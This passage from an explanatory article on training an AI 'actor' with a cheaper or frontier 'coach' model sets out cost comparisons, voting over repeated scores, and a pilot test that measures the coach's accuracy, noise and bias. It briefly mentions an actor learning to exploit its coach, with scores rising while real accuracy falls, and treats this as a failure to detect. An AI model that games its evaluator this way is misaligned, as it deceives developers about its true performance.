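| Cost of the actor | Total with the frontier coach | Total with the small coach, same attempts | Limit on m |
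|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | $4,240 | $290 | 14.6 |
| $2,400 | $6,400 | $2,450 | 2.6 |
| $24,000 | $28,000 | $24,050 | 1.16 |

If the actor is cheap to run, the small coach saves money even if it slows training tenfold. If the actor costs $2,400, the small coach would barely save money at a slowdown of 2.5, and would not at the slowdown of almost four that the learning equation predicts as bad attempts fall from 10 to 1 per cent. For an agent whose attempts involve hours of computation, a frontier coach can pay for itself by reducing the number of attempts by a seventh.

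Taking a vote over several readings by the small coach is often a better use of money than using a single reading or the frontier coach. Five readings would cost $250. If their errors were independent, voting would raise J from 0.40 to 0.66 and reduce the slowdown from 2.2 to 1.35 when half of the actor's attempts are bad. With an actor that costs $2,400, the total would then be about $3,600, compared with $5,500 for single readings and $6,400 for the frontier coach. Correlated errors would reduce this saving.

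The calculation applies only if the weak coach eventually reaches the same result. If the actor learns to exploit the coach, no value of m is large enough.

### A pilot test with the actor's own work

A coach's accuracy on public tests is a poor predictor of how well it teaches, so a team should test the coach on actions from the team's own actor. In one workable test, the actor attempts 50 tasks four times each, and the candidate coach scores all 200 attempts three times. The team also needs reference judgments from known answers, experts, reruns or a stronger model. At the prices above, the small coach's 600 scores would cost $0.75, and a single set of judgments from the frontier model would cost $20.

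The acceptance rates for good and bad actions, g and b, give J = g − b. Its standard error is

SE(J) = √( g(1 − g)/n_good + b(1 − b)/n_bad )

With 100 actions of each kind, a coach with g = 0.75 and b = 0.35 has an estimated J of 0.40, give or take 0.13. This is precise enough to rule out a useless coach but not to choose between two similar ones. With 400 of each, the margin falls to about 0.06.

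The repeated scores show how much noise there is. If ν² is the average variance of the three scores of the same action, then

spread = (variance of the averages within a task) − ν²/3

If the averages for attempts at the same task have a variance of 1.5 and ν² is 3, the spread is 0.5 and the other 1.0 is noise. A spread close to zero means the coach can't tell the actor's attempts apart, as with the 8-billion-parameter probe.

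If the reference scores use the same scale, the team can also estimate whether more votes would help. It subtracts the reference from each average score and calculates the variance of these errors. Removing ν²/3 leaves τ², the variance of the errors that persist across readings, and

ρ = τ²/(τ² + ν²)

A high ρ argues for a different coach or better information, since further readings by the same one would bring little.

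To look for bias, the team should compare errors on short and long answers, on code that ran and code that crashed, and on work by different agents. Differences between attempts at the same task matter most, because the same bonus for every attempt at a task cancels out on average. Reading some of the accepted mistakes may reveal patterns nobody thought to measure. If the reference judgments come from a model, experts should check a sample of them. In the probe study, a person agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9 per cent of criteria, weighted by importance, and disagreed most often about completeness and clarity.

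A team should test a coach that writes comments by measuring the actor's success on a second attempt. The controls should include a retry with a generic instruction and a retry where the actor rereads its own work. If the actor will work without the coach, the team should also train the actor briefly and test its first attempts.

The team has to repeat the test on new attempts during training, because J can fall as the actor changes. Some small coaches in Wang's experiments lost much of their ability to reject wrong answers within 20 to 40 steps, so testing every 10 steps would be sensible at first. If the coach's scores rise while J falls, the team should return to a checkpoint from before the decline and continue with a better coach.
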